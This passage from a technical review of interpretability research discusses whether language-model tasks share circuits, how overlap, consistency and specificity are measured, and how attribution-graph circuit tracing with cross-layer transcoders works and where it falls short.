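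The overlap may be smaller in larger models. In a preliminary analysis, Merullo and colleagues compared the ten heads that most directly affect the output on each task. The two tasks shared five of these heads in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. But in GPT-2 XL, five of the top ten heads for the names task acted as movers or negative movers on both tasks, though they mattered much less for colours. A larger model has more heads that can fill a given role, so it may reuse the wiring pattern with different heads.

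### Sequences and string edits

Lan, Torr and Barez (2023), in *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, chose tasks that are more alike: continuing a sequence of numerals, number words or months. In GPT-2 Small, the circuits for all three tasks included the same heads in layers 4, 7 and 9. Removing any one of these heads from a circuit lowered the logit difference by 28–73%, depending on the head and the task.

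The three heads appear to have different roles. The head in layer 4 detects neighbouring members of a sequence. When a prompt contained months in order and numerals in random order, this head connected the months with each other but did not connect the numerals. The head in layer 7 brings this information to the last position, and the head in layer 9 is a successor head that attends to the latest member. The right answer usually became the model's top prediction only after the MLP block in layer 9, so Lan and colleagues think this block is mainly responsible for finding the next member.

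Lan and colleagues found heads with similar roles in Llama-2-7B and tested whether sequence tasks and arithmetic share attention heads. Ablating the heads for any of the three sequence tasks made the model fail on at least 98% of two-digit additions and 92% of subtractions. Ablating random sets of heads made it fail on 33% and 20%, respectively. They take this as a sign that the tasks share circuits. But a random set is a weak control, because the heads used for sequence tasks might be necessary for almost any task. Ablating the circuit of an unrelated task would have been a better comparison.

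In *Circuit Compositions* (2024), Mondorf, Wold and Plank tried to combine circuits. They trained a small encoder-decoder transformer on ten string edits, such as copying a string, reversing it, repeating it, or swapping its first and last symbols. For each edit, they found a circuit made of individual entries in the outputs of attention and MLP blocks.

Most of the copy circuit was contained in the other circuits. The circuits for repeating and swapping could also copy, but the copy circuit could not repeat or swap, as we would expect if copying is a step in the other tasks. However, overlap did not reliably predict which tasks a circuit could perform. The circuits for reversing, swapping and shifting overlapped more than most, but did comparatively badly on one another's tasks.

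The score also depended on which tokens Mondorf and colleagues counted. Copying and swapping give the same output except at the two ends of the string. The copy circuit's faithfulness on the swap task was 0.64 when they averaged over all tokens, but only 0.01 when they counted just the tokens on which the two tasks differ.

Neither the repeat circuit nor the reverse circuit could "echo" a string (copy it and then add its last symbol again), but a circuit containing the units of both got 78% of echo problems right. Combining circuits could also lower accuracy, as when the reverse circuit solved up to 96% of reversals by itself but 45% when combined with the swap circuit. Mondorf and colleagues suggest that the added units shift the activations to a region where the model can do the new task. If so, the combination could work even if the model itself doesn't build echoing out of repeating and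 reversing.

### The same algorithm in separately trained models

Studies of universality have also found that algorithms recur more reliably than the units that carry them out. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained small networks on group composition problems, such as working out which single rotation of a square has the same effect as two rotations in a row. The networks consistently learned versions of one algorithm, but the version each network learned and the order in which its parts developed were arbitrary. Chughtai and colleagues call this mixed evidence for universality.

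*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) similarly found that language models used the same algorithm for identifying indirect objects throughout training and across model sizes, even when different attention heads took over its steps. Larger models had larger circuits with more stable components, though these could still change considerably late in training.

*Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) examines whether two teams training models with the same architecture and data would get the same attention heads. According to the paper, researchers should not use a circuit from one model to explain a subject, such as a disease the model has learned about, until they have found it again in models trained from other random starting points.

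According to *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), two training runs can learn the same features in rotated form. Suppose one model represents "plural" as (1, 0) and "past tense" as (0, 1), and another represents them as (0, 1) and (−1, 0). Rotating the first pair by 90° gives the second. An analyst who compared the models without first aligning them would wrongly conclude that they had learned different things. The evidence comes from a two-layer transformer and Pythia-70m, so the finding may not apply to large models.

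*What, Where, and How* (2026), a study of models for computer code, argues that universality has different aspects that should be tested separately, rather than as one yes-or-no question, because the answers can differ. Similarly, tasks within one model can share an algorithm, wiring, or individual units, and a number like 78% measures only how many units they share.

### Consistency, specificity and overlap

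*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) raises a problem with all three studies of reuse. Two tasks may share a unit because they share an algorithm, or because nearly every task needs that unit. To separate these explanations, Li and Subramani compared circuits for six tasks in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. The tasks were two-digit addition, Boolean logic, indirect objects, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, easy science questions and hard science questions.

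For each of 1,000 examples per task, they scored all the units and kept the top 10% as that example's circuit. The task's circuit consists of the units that appear in at least half of these 1,000 circuits. They used two scoring methods, EAP-IG and RelP, which both estimate a unit's effect from gradients, and two kinds of unit: components (attention heads and whole MLP blocks) and single MLP neurons.

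If *Cᵢ* is the circuit for example *i* and *S* is the circuit for the task, then

consistency = average over examples of |*S* ∩ *Cᵢ*| / |*Cᵢ*|

where the bars mean the number of units in a set. Consistency is 1 if every example has the same circuit. To measure specificity, Li and Subramani ablated one task's circuit at a time and recorded the drop in accuracy on 200 new examples:

specificity gap = drop from ablating the task's own circuit − average drop from ablating the other tasks' circuits

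A gap of zero means that other tasks' circuits matter as much to the task as its own. Finally, the Jaccard index measures how far two circuits *A* and *B* overlap:

Jaccard index = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

The Jaccard index is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits with nothing in common. Two random circuits that each contain 10% of a large model's units would have an index of about 0.05.

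Here is a small invented case. Four examples of a task have these circuits:

| Example | Units in its circuit | Share that belongs to the task's circuit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a, b, c, d | 4/4 |
| 2 | a, b, c, e | 3/4 |
| 3 | a, b, d, f | 3/4 |
| 4 | a, c, g, h | 2/4 |

Units a, b, c and d each appear in at least two of the four examples, so they form the task's circuit, and the consistency is (1 + 0.75 + 0.75 + 0.5) / 4 = 75%. If another task's circuit is a, b, c and x, the two circuits share three of their five distinct units, so the Jaccard index is 0.6. Suppose ablating the task's own circuit lowers its accuracy by 60 points, and ablating the circuits of two other tasks lowers it by 55 and 45. The specificity gap is 60 − (55 + 45) / 2 = 10 points. Someone who ran only the first ablation might have concluded from the 60-point drop that the circuit was specific to the task.

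### Units that every task needs

Neither kind of unit was both consistent and specific:

| Units | Method | Median consistency | Average specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Components | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

These figures come from setting the ablated units to zero. Setting them to their average values on corrupted prompts gave similar results, with EAP-IG gaps of 1.6 points for components and 36.1 for neurons.

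Component circuits are so unspecific because they consist largely of the same MLP blocks. In Gemma 2 2B, this overlap is almost inevitable. The model has 234 components, including 26 MLP blocks, so the top 10% is 24 components. With EAP-IG, over 90% of these, or at least 22, are MLP blocks. Any two sets of 22 blocks chosen from 26 must share at least 18. Two such circuits would therefore have a Jaccard index of 18/30, or 0.6, even if they had no other components in common. Li and Subramani measured values between 0.62 and 1 in the two Gemma models, so the small number of MLP blocks explains much of the overlap.

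Units that belong to only one of two circuits could still be specific to that circuit's task. To check this, Li and Subramani ablated those units separately. For most tasks, this hurt other tasks at least as much as the task itself. Addition was the exception, losing 95% of its accuracy while the other tasks lost an average of 25%.

The method also affected the circuit more than the task did. With components as units, EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an average Jaccard index of 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an index of 0.56. High overlap between tasks is therefore hard to interpret unless we know how much two methods, or two runs of one method, agree on a single task.

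### Why neurons look inconsistent

The consistency measure counts all neurons equally, so a value of 3.9% may understate how much the examples share the neurons that matter most. The models have 229,000 to 350,000 neurons, so each example's circuit contains at least 22,000, and many of these probably have little effect. The few that recur are important, since ablating them reduced accuracy more than ablating an equally large random set. The difference averaged about half of a task's original accuracy. This fits with Arora and colleagues' result that about 200 neurons were enough for subject–verb agreement.

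Consistency also counts only identical units, so it can miss an algorithm that uses different units for different inputs. Li and Subramani found signs of this when they repeated their tests on Gemma 2 2B using sparse autoencoder features. For indirect objects, 256 features recurred in at least half of the examples, but ablating all of them left accuracy at 100%. Ablating each example's own most important features made the correct name far less likely. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that pick out the right name vary from example to example. A mover head can copy any name, whereas a feature for "Mary" doesn't help when the answer is "Alice". If different features play the same role for different names, the consistency score will be low even though the motif recurs.

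Feature circuits otherwise behaved much like neuron circuits. Their average consistency was 17.3%, compared with 9.4% for neuron circuits in the same model, and most of the difference came from addition. Ablating a task's own feature circuit removed 28.3% more of the task's original accuracy than ablating other tasks' feature circuits did, compared with 29.7% for neuron circuits. Feature circuits were about a tenth the size of neuron circuits. These results come from one model, but they give little support to the idea that learned features would make circuits both consistent and specific.

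### Shared machinery

Li and Subramani also offer a more positive interpretation of low specificity. Training may lead models to develop parts that they use for many tasks, and this reuse could help them generalise to new ones. On this view, the shared parts are worth studying for their own sake.

In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to the circuits of all six tasks. Fourteen were MLP blocks, which Li and Subramani did not analyse further. Of the three attention heads, one mostly attended to the marker at the beginning of the text, which is common for an inactive head. Another attended to the tokens that mattered for each task. On average, 34% of its attention went to the digits in addition problems, 47% to the "true" and "false" in Boolean problems, and 47% to the names in indirect-object sentences. The third attended unusually strongly to the answer labels in multiple-choice questions.

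This evidence is weak because it rests on attention weights alone. But a head that finds the relevant words in any prompt would be a plausible general-purpose part. If most of what tasks share is like this, we can learn something from the overlap about how the model processes text in general, but little about how it solves a particular problem.

The result weakens some of the earlier findings more than others. Lan and colleagues compared their ablations only with random sets, and Li and Subramani's results show that this comparison can be misleading. Ablating most component circuits did more damage than ablating random sets of the same size and makeup, yet those circuits were no more important to their own task than to others. Merullo and colleagues' case is stronger because they counted only attention heads, so shared MLP blocks can't explain the 78% overlap, and they found much less overlap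 with two unrelated tasks. They also showed that one role affects another in the same way on both tasks. But they compared only four tasks, and the overlap in heads had disappeared by GPT-2 XL.

Li and Subramani didn't test models above 4 billion parameters or tasks that need several steps. Larger models might have enough capacity for circuits that are both consistent and specific. Multi-step tasks matter more for accounts of reasoning, and we don't know whether their circuits would overlap in the same way.

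### Two mechanisms in one circuit

Comparing tasks only makes sense if each task has one mechanism. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested what happens when this is false by mixing addition with entity binding. In the entity binding task, a prompt lists which object is in which box and then asks what a particular box contains.

In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the circuits for addition and entity binding each failed on the other task. The addition circuit had a faithfulness of −0.17 on entity binding, worse than ablating everything, and the entity-binding circuit scored 0.12 on addition. But a single circuit found on an equal mixture of both tasks scored 0.92 on addition, as high as the addition circuit itself, and 0.70 on entity binding, higher than the entity-binding circuit's 0.60. The same thing happened with other pairs of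 tasks, in two other models, and with other search methods.

The reason is that these methods average each edge's score over all the examples before choosing edges. Suppose that a model has three edges with these effects:

| Edge | Effect on addition | Effect on entity binding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Keeping the top two edges gives a circuit of edges 1 and 2, which does fairly well on both tasks. But no single example uses both edges, and the circuit leaves out the only edge that both tasks use. The real mixture was less extreme, since 28% of the edges in its circuit were in both tasks' separate circuits. Another 15% were only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity binding circuit, and 2% in neither. Across all the mixtures, 88–99% of the edges were in at least one of the separate circuits, so the search had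 mostly merged two circuits rather than finding a general mechanism behind both tasks.

A faithfulness score can't reveal this, because it tests whether the circuit preserves the behaviour. A circuit made of two mechanisms preserves two behaviours.

### Variants of one task

Nobody would mix addition and entity binding by accident, but one task can also contain several mechanisms. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the wording, the difficulty or the kind of words in the prompt. For example, they added a third person to the indirect-object sentences. They then took pairs of variants and tested whether the circuit found on one was about as faithful on the other as that variant's own circuit. They did this for 136 pairs in three models:

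| Task | Transfers both ways | Transfers one way | Transfers neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Indirect objects | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated sequences | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Only 43 of the 136 pairs (32%) transferred both ways. This figure depends heavily on the 101 entity-binding pairs, many of which differ only in which item of a list the prompt asks about. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a circuit found on questions about the first of eight items had a faithfulness of 0.93 on such questions, but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Of the other 35 pairs, 15 (43%) transferred both ways. All nine pairs for repeated sequences did, which is a good sign for induction heads, since this is the standard task for studying them.

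Transfer in only one direction, the most common result, may mean that the two variants use different mechanisms that partly overlap. It may also mean that the harder variant uses everything the easier one does and more, just as a circuit for adding three numbers might well contain everything needed for adding two. In that case, calling them two mechanisms would be misleading. The seven pairs that transferred in neither direction are much better evidence of different mechanisms, but they are only 5% of the total.

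Counting shared edges would not have distinguished these cases. The median Jaccard index was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way, and 0.45 for pairs that transferred neither way, so even the pairs that did not transfer shared many edges.

Rai and colleagues counted a transfer as a failure only if the loss was larger than the variation they expected from the choice of test prompts. This threshold doesn't account for variation in the circuit search, which might have returned a different circuit for another set of prompts from the same variant.

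*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) suggests that such variation can be large. It compares circuits that ACDC found in five Pythia models under five input conditions, with three independent runs for each. Of the edges that seemed specific to one condition, 87–93% appeared in only one run, whereas 57–82% of the edges common to all five conditions appeared in every run. A circuit containing only these common edges produced nearly the same layer-by-layer predictions as the full circuit. Most of the apparent differences between conditions in that study were therefore noise around one mechanism. This is a reason not to treat every difference in edges as a difference in mechanism, although it doesn't explain Rai and colleagues' largest drops in faithfulness.

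### Sorting examples before averaging

Rai and colleagues' remedy is to sort the examples into groups and find a circuit for each. They propose doing this automatically, without telling the algorithm which variant an example belongs to:

1. For each example, use EAP-IG to score every edge.
2. Keep the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total score, and record only whether each edge is in this set.
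3. Compress this list of up to a million yes-or-no values into 20 numbers that preserve as much of the variation as possible.
4. Group examples with similar numbers, using a standard clustering method.
5. Run an ordinary circuit search on each group.

The method worked well for mixtures of different tasks. In GPT-2 Small, Rai and colleagues mixed indirect-object sentences with repeated sequences, and the method produced seven groups, each containing examples of only one task. The circuits for the indirect-object groups were faithful on those sentences but nearly useless on the repeated sequences, and the reverse was true of the circuits for the sequence groups. When the researchers split the examples at random instead, every group contained both tasks and every circuit was faithful to both.

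Within one task, the results were more mixed. For the seven pairs of variants that transferred in neither direction, the method put all of the indirect-object examples and 87–99% of the entity-binding examples in groups dominated by one variant. However, the circuits found on these groups divided the variants between them clearly in only four of the seven pairs, and weakly in a fifth. Random splits produced some division in two of the seven. For the other 129 pairs, sorting the examples was not consistently better than splitting them at random.

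The method also depends on how well the scores reflect what the model does. EAP-IG and RelP often disagree about which components matter, so they might well sort the same examples differently. The analyst must also choose the number of groups. For variants of one task, Rai and colleagues set it to the number of variants they had written, because the automatic choice produced too many groups. An analyst with an ordinary dataset wouldn't know how many variants it contains.

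Rai and colleagues therefore treat the groups as hypotheses. An analyst still has to read the examples in a group to find what they have in common, then test whether the group's circuit fails on the other groups. The method also has no settled way to assign a new prompt to a group, so it can't yet predict which mechanism the model will use for that prompt.

### Checks before saying "the same circuit"

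Suppose a researcher finds one circuit for closing brackets and another for closing quotation marks, and the two share 70% of their units. The researcher should run several checks before concluding that the model uses the same circuit for both.

The researcher should search for the bracket circuit several times with different prompts, and at least once with another method. If two of these searches find circuits that share only 70% of their units, a 70% overlap between the bracket and quotation-mark circuits is as high as we could expect. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), which looks for circuits that distinguish living from non-living things, reports three searches with different random seeds and different subsets of the data. The resulting circuits had Jaccard indices between 0.8 and 1.

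**Overlap should be compared with that of unrelated tasks.** If the bracket circuit shares 70% of its units with the circuit for another punctuation task, but also 65% with the circuit for naming capital cities, the 70% is little evidence of a mechanism specific to punctuation. Heads and MLP blocks are best reported separately, because a few MLP blocks that appear in every circuit can raise the overlap of any pair. Repeating the comparison with neurons shows whether the two tasks use the same parts of those blocks.

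**Ablation tests need demanding controls.** Ablating the bracket circuit should harm bracket closing more than ablating an unrelated task's circuit does. Control sets drawn from the units ranked just below the circuit are a harder test than sets drawn from the whole model. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, ablating the 20 highest-ranked edges in GPT-2 left a faithfulness of 0.014, while the most damaging of 100 sets of 20 edges drawn from those ranked 21st to 200th left 0.758.

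If the two tasks share a circuit, the bracket circuit should be able to close quotation marks, and the quotation circuit should be able to close brackets. The researcher should test both directions and count only the tokens where the two tasks have different answers, as Mondorf and colleagues did with copying and swapping. If the circuit transfers in only one direction, the researcher should claim only that one task may use part of the other's circuit.

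**Ruling out a shared answer format.** Both tasks end with a punctuation mark, so the units they share may only help the model produce punctuation. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) similarly acknowledges that its comparison of two tasks with yes-or-no answers can't distinguish a shared way of combining evidence from a shared way of answering. A third task with the same kind of answer but a different problem, such as choosing between a full stop and a question mark, would help test this.

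To check whether a task uses more than one mechanism, the researcher should vary the prompts, for instance by nesting the brackets more deeply, and report faithfulness for each variant as well as the average. Small differences between variants don't necessarily mean there is a new mechanism. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* describes an earlier study in which the indirect-object circuit still worked on altered prompts, but with additional input edges.

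A researcher can test whether the same roles appear in both tasks by erasing the "already has a partner" mark in each. If the tasks share a motif, the model should make the same kind of mistake in both. This test works even if different heads do the marking, so it could give evidence of a motif, though not of a shared circuit, when the overlap in units is close to zero.

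## Grouping features into named steps

A circuit of 200 neurons can be faithful, consistent and specific to its task without making it clear how the model gets its answer. To describe the computation in words, an analyst has to decide which units do the same job, name each group, and draw arrows between the groups. In March 2025, Anthropic researchers published a method for this called circuit tracing. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) explains the method, and a companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025), applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model.

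The method produces an attribution graph for a single prompt, showing which features contributed to which others and to the output. Even after pruning, the graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, but the diagrams most readers see have about five to ten boxes.

### Replacing the MLPs

A transcoder imitates one MLP block using sparse features. In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. If *aₖ* is the list of feature activations at layer *k*, and *D*(*k*→*n*) is the matrix that converts them into output at layer *n*, then the CLT's estimate of the MLP output at layer *n* is

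*ŷₙ* = *D*(1→*n*) *a*₁ + *D*(2→*n*) *a*₂ + … + *D*(*n*→*n*) *aₙ*

Ameisen and colleagues let features span layers because models often amplify the same information repeatedly. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders, one per layer, gave a path of seven Copenhagen features in a row. The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) merged them into features in the first layer. The CLT graph is easier to read, but it doesn't show that Copenhagen and Denmark features kept reinforcing each other in the per-layer version. If the original model does this too, the CLT graph leaves out part of how the model works.

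Substituting the CLT for all the MLPs gives a replacement model. For an 18-layer research model, the largest CLT had 10 million features, and the replacement model's top prediction matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. This test was fairly hard, since it used only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. Barez and colleagues still gave a figure of about 50% in November 2026. The match can be much closer on narrower text. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports a 98.7% match for a small Qwen3 model with per-layer transcoders, on prompts from its own memory tasks.

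Errors also build up from layer to layer. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found that an image classifier did nearly as well when CLTs replaced only its last MLPs, but got worse when they replaced all of them. Per-layer transcoders gave similar results. In *DifFRACT* (2026), replacing all 32 of the studied MLPs in an image generator preserved the composition and style of its images but changed small objects and textures.

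### A graph for one prompt

A replacement model whose output differs from the original's half the time is a poor basis for explaining any particular answer. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a *local* replacement model for each prompt. They add the CLT's reconstruction errors back as error nodes with constant values, and they freeze the attention patterns and rescaling factors at their values from the original run.

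The local model's activations and output then match the original's exactly on that prompt. The error nodes guarantee this match, so it is not evidence that the CLT is good. A badly trained CLT would match too, with most of the output coming from error nodes.

Freezing the attention patterns also makes the graph simple to calculate. The only nonlinear step left is each feature's own activation threshold, so the effect of one feature on another is

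edge from *s* to *t* = activation of *s* × weight from *s* to *t*

and a feature's total input is the sum of its incoming edges. Suppose a "say Austin" feature receives 2.0 from a "Texas" feature, 1.5 from "say a capital", 0.5 from "Dallas" and 0.3 from an error node. Its input is 4.3, and without the "Texas" feature it would be 2.3. No approximation by gradients is necessary, as it was for the edges in a patching-based circuit, but the arithmetic is exact only for the local replacement model.

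Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so tracing stops there. In one case, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a request, written in scrambled capitals, for malware. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers could not determine what triggered the refusal. The graphs also leave out inactive features by default. If a model answers because something suppressed its "can't answer" features, the analyst has to suspect this and add those features to the graph.

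### Pruning

About a hundred features are active at each token, and even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To decide what to keep, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and scale the edges so that each node's inputs add up to 1. With *A* as the resulting matrix, the influence of every node on every other, along paths of any length, is

*B* = *A* + *A*² + *A*³ + …

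If "Dallas" supplies 0.5 of the input to "Texas", and "Austin" gets 0.4 of its input from "Texas" and 0.1 directly from "Dallas", the influence of "Dallas" on "Austin" is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.3. The algorithm keeps the nodes that together account for about 80% of the influence on the output, then prunes the edges between them. This typically leaves one in 10 nodes and one in 500 edges.

Stricter pruning makes the graph easier to read but less complete. The completeness score measures how much of the input to important nodes comes from features still in the graph, with pruned nodes counting as errors. For one prompt about an acronym, the results were:

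| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

### Grouping by hand

The analyst makes the last reduction, from dozens or hundreds of nodes to a handful of boxes. In another acronym example, the research model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Three features are active on "Digital", each responding to the word in different cases and contexts. For this prompt, only the word's first letter matters, and all three features excite the same later nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues combined them into one supernode.

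They had no fixed rule for grouping features. Depending on the claim they wanted to make, they grouped features that respond to similar texts, promote similar tokens, or have similar edges. They tried several kinds of automatic clustering, but none could produce all the groupings they needed. They describe the process as "inherently somewhat subjective".

Some grouping is unavoidable because the CLT divides concepts so finely. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Each "say 'during'" feature was active on only some of the prompts, and features from larger CLTs tended to be even more specific. If an analyst treated every feature as a separate step, the same mechanism would look different on almost every prompt.

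The arrow between two supernodes is a weighted average. For each member of the target group, the analyst adds up the input it gets from the source group, then gives more weight to members that get most of their input from outside their own group. Suppose one "Texas" feature gets 0.6 of its input from the "Dallas" group and 0.8 from outside the "Texas" group in all, while another gets 0.1 and 0.2. The arrow's strength is

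(0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1) / (0.8 + 0.2) = 0.5

The plain average would be 0.35. An arrow's strength therefore depends on which features are in the group as well as on the edges in the graph.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might work out that the state is Texas and then recall its capital, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

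Lindsey and colleagues grouped the features in the graph into supernodes such as "Dallas", "Texas", "capital", "say a capital" and "say Austin". One path runs from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "say Austin", and another from "capital" to "say a capital" to "say Austin". "Dallas" features also have direct positive connections to "Austin" features. The researchers conclude that the model performs genuine two-step reasoning alongside this shortcut.

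A path from Dallas to Texas to Austin, plus a direct path from Dallas to Austin, forms a feed-forward loop, and Lindsey and colleagues note that this motif is common in biology. But transformers produce such loops by default, so one example can't show that they occur more often than by chance. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) announces software by Michael Kenney for studying this question, which applies motif analysis from systems biology to attribution graphs.

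To test their diagram, Lindsey and colleagues inhibited each group in turn in the original model by setting its features to a negative multiple of their normal values. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened the "Texas" and "say Austin" features but barely affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" but left "Texas" largely unchanged. When they inhibited "say a capital", the model gave answers that weren't capitals.

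They then obtained a group of "California" features from the same question about Oakland. When they inhibited the "Texas" group on the Dallas prompt and activated the "California" group, the model answered "Sacramento". Similar swaps worked with other places, but the features for places that weren't US states sometimes had to be activated more strongly, which may mean that these places fit less naturally into this circuit.

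### What supports each part of the conclusion

The graph lists active features and how strongly they affect one another in the local replacement model. Both paths come from it, including the shortcut, which an analyst looking only for two-step reasoning could easily have missed. But it does not show where one step ends and the next begins.

The analyst chooses the groups and their names. One feature in the "Texas" group responds to text about law and government in Texas. Calling it "Texas" ignores the legal part, which is sensible for this prompt but might be wrong for another. The graph contains features that excite other features, and the analyst also has to judge whether a chain of two such effects counts as "reasoning".

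Only the interventions involve the original model, and some of them test very little. Suppose the graph contains a chain from A to B to C. Researchers suppress A by changing what it adds to the residual stream, with the attention patterns still frozen, so B falls almost automatically. Ameisen and colleagues say this effect comes "for free", and the real test is whether C and the output also change. The drop in the "Texas" features after inhibiting "Dallas" is therefore poor evidence, while the switch to other capitals is much better. Lindsey and colleagues also treat changes in the output as the most important check.

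The researchers chose the labels and groups before measuring the effects, so they couldn't redraw a group to fit the results. However, researchers using this method typically try several ranges of layers and report the one with the largest effect, and they often have to push features well beyond their normal values.

The "Sacramento" result is good evidence that the model can choose a capital based on the state these features represent. It doesn't establish how much of the model's normal preference for "Austin" comes through "Texas" and how much through the shortcut. To find out, a researcher could suppress the "Dallas" features while holding the "Texas" features at their normal values, then suppress "Texas" while holding "Dallas" at its normal values.

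### How often the method works

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and say that the cases they published are successes. The estimate measures how often they learned something, not how often their explanations are right. The successful quarter is also unlikely to be representative, because it favours prompts whose intermediate steps happen to match available features. These cases could therefore make a model's computation look more like a chain of nameable concepts than it usually is.

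Ameisen and colleagues also tested the graphs more systematically, by ablating every feature in the graph on 20 prompts and comparing the effects on later features with the influence the graph predicted. The rank correlation was 0.72, so the graph is a fairly good guide to which features affect which. In a separate test, they made the same small change in the original model and the local replacement model. One layer later, the resulting changes in the two models pointed in similar directions, with a cosine of about 0.8. Over more layers the directions diverged, and the sizes diverged even more, so there is more reason to doubt long chains of steps than short ones.

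Learned features may not be the best nodes for this purpose. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) measured how closely substitutes for an MLP match the real MLP's response to small changes in the input. In the late layers of three Gemma 3 models, transcoders scored 0.1–0.2 lower than a sparse selection of the MLP's own neurons. Most of what the transcoders got right came from features that were close to single neurons.

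### Explaining where the model attends

Because attention patterns are frozen, the graphs can't show why heads attend where they do. Ameisen and colleagues say that in many cases this makes the graphs essentially useless. For example, the model completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph has an edge from the first "Sally" to the output, but it doesn't show the model matching one "Aunt" with the other, which is the main function of an induction head. Likewise, if the model answers "B" to a multiple-choice question, the graph traces the answer to the letter "B" in the prompt but doesn't show how the model chose it.

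In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) fill in part of this gap. If a sparse autoencoder breaks the residual streams at the two positions into features, a head's attention score becomes a sum over pairs of features:

score = sum over *i* and *j* of *aᵢ bⱼ* (*vᵢ*ᵀ QK *wⱼ*) + terms for biases and errors

Here *aᵢ* and *vᵢ* are the strength and direction of a feature at the attending position, and *bⱼ* and *wⱼ* are those of a feature at the position it might attend to. An analyst can list the largest terms to find candidate reasons for the head's attention. Kamath and colleagues also calculate how much each head contributes to each edge, so the analyst knows which heads to look at.

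For the Aunt Sally prompt, the important heads responded partly to names in general and partly to names of aunts and uncles. This mechanism is broader than matching identical tokens. When the researchers removed the "name of aunt or uncle" feature from what these heads could match, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and suggested generic aunt names. In the multiple-choice example, the heads attended to the option with active "correct answer" features, and moving those features to another option changed the model's answer. However, error nodes hid most of how the model identified the correct option.

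The method also has drawbacks. Kamath and colleagues use features of the residual stream instead of transcoder features, so effects through the MLPs are no longer linear. The score for one position also doesn't fully explain how much attention it receives, because the softmax makes that depend on the scores of the other positions too.

Researchers are working on this problem from several directions:

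- The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University replaced the attention layers with sparse, interpretable units too. Lin and colleagues have made such graphs available for Qwen3-1.7B, including a new version of the Dallas graph with attention nodes.
- *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) changes the model itself. After GPT-2 had further training to make its attention sparse, explaining 90% of the attribution took 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions.
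- Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, split the space in which heads compare positions into a few interpretable parts.
- Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, built a tool for examining what a head does across many texts.

### Clustering neurons by what they read and write

Labelling one graph by hand can take a researcher one or two hours, which rules out studying thousands of them. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) automate the whole process, using MLP neurons as units. They describe each neuron by an attribution profile with two parts:

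input attribution from a token = token vector · gradient of the neuron's activation

output contribution to a logit = neuron's activation × gradient of that logit

ADAG groups neurons that both respond to the same tokens in the prompt and push the output in the same direction. For each prompt, it calculates the cosine *p* between two neurons' input attributions and the cosine *q* between their output contributions. It sets negative values to zero, then combines the two as 2*pq* / (*p* + *q*). If *p* is 0.9 and *q* is 0.1, the result is 0.18, whereas a simple average would be 0.5. ADAG therefore separates a neuron that responds to "Dallas" and promotes "Austin" from one that responds to "Dallas" but suppresses "Austin". It averages these scores over prompts and runs a standard clustering algorithm. Language models then write and score a description of each cluster.

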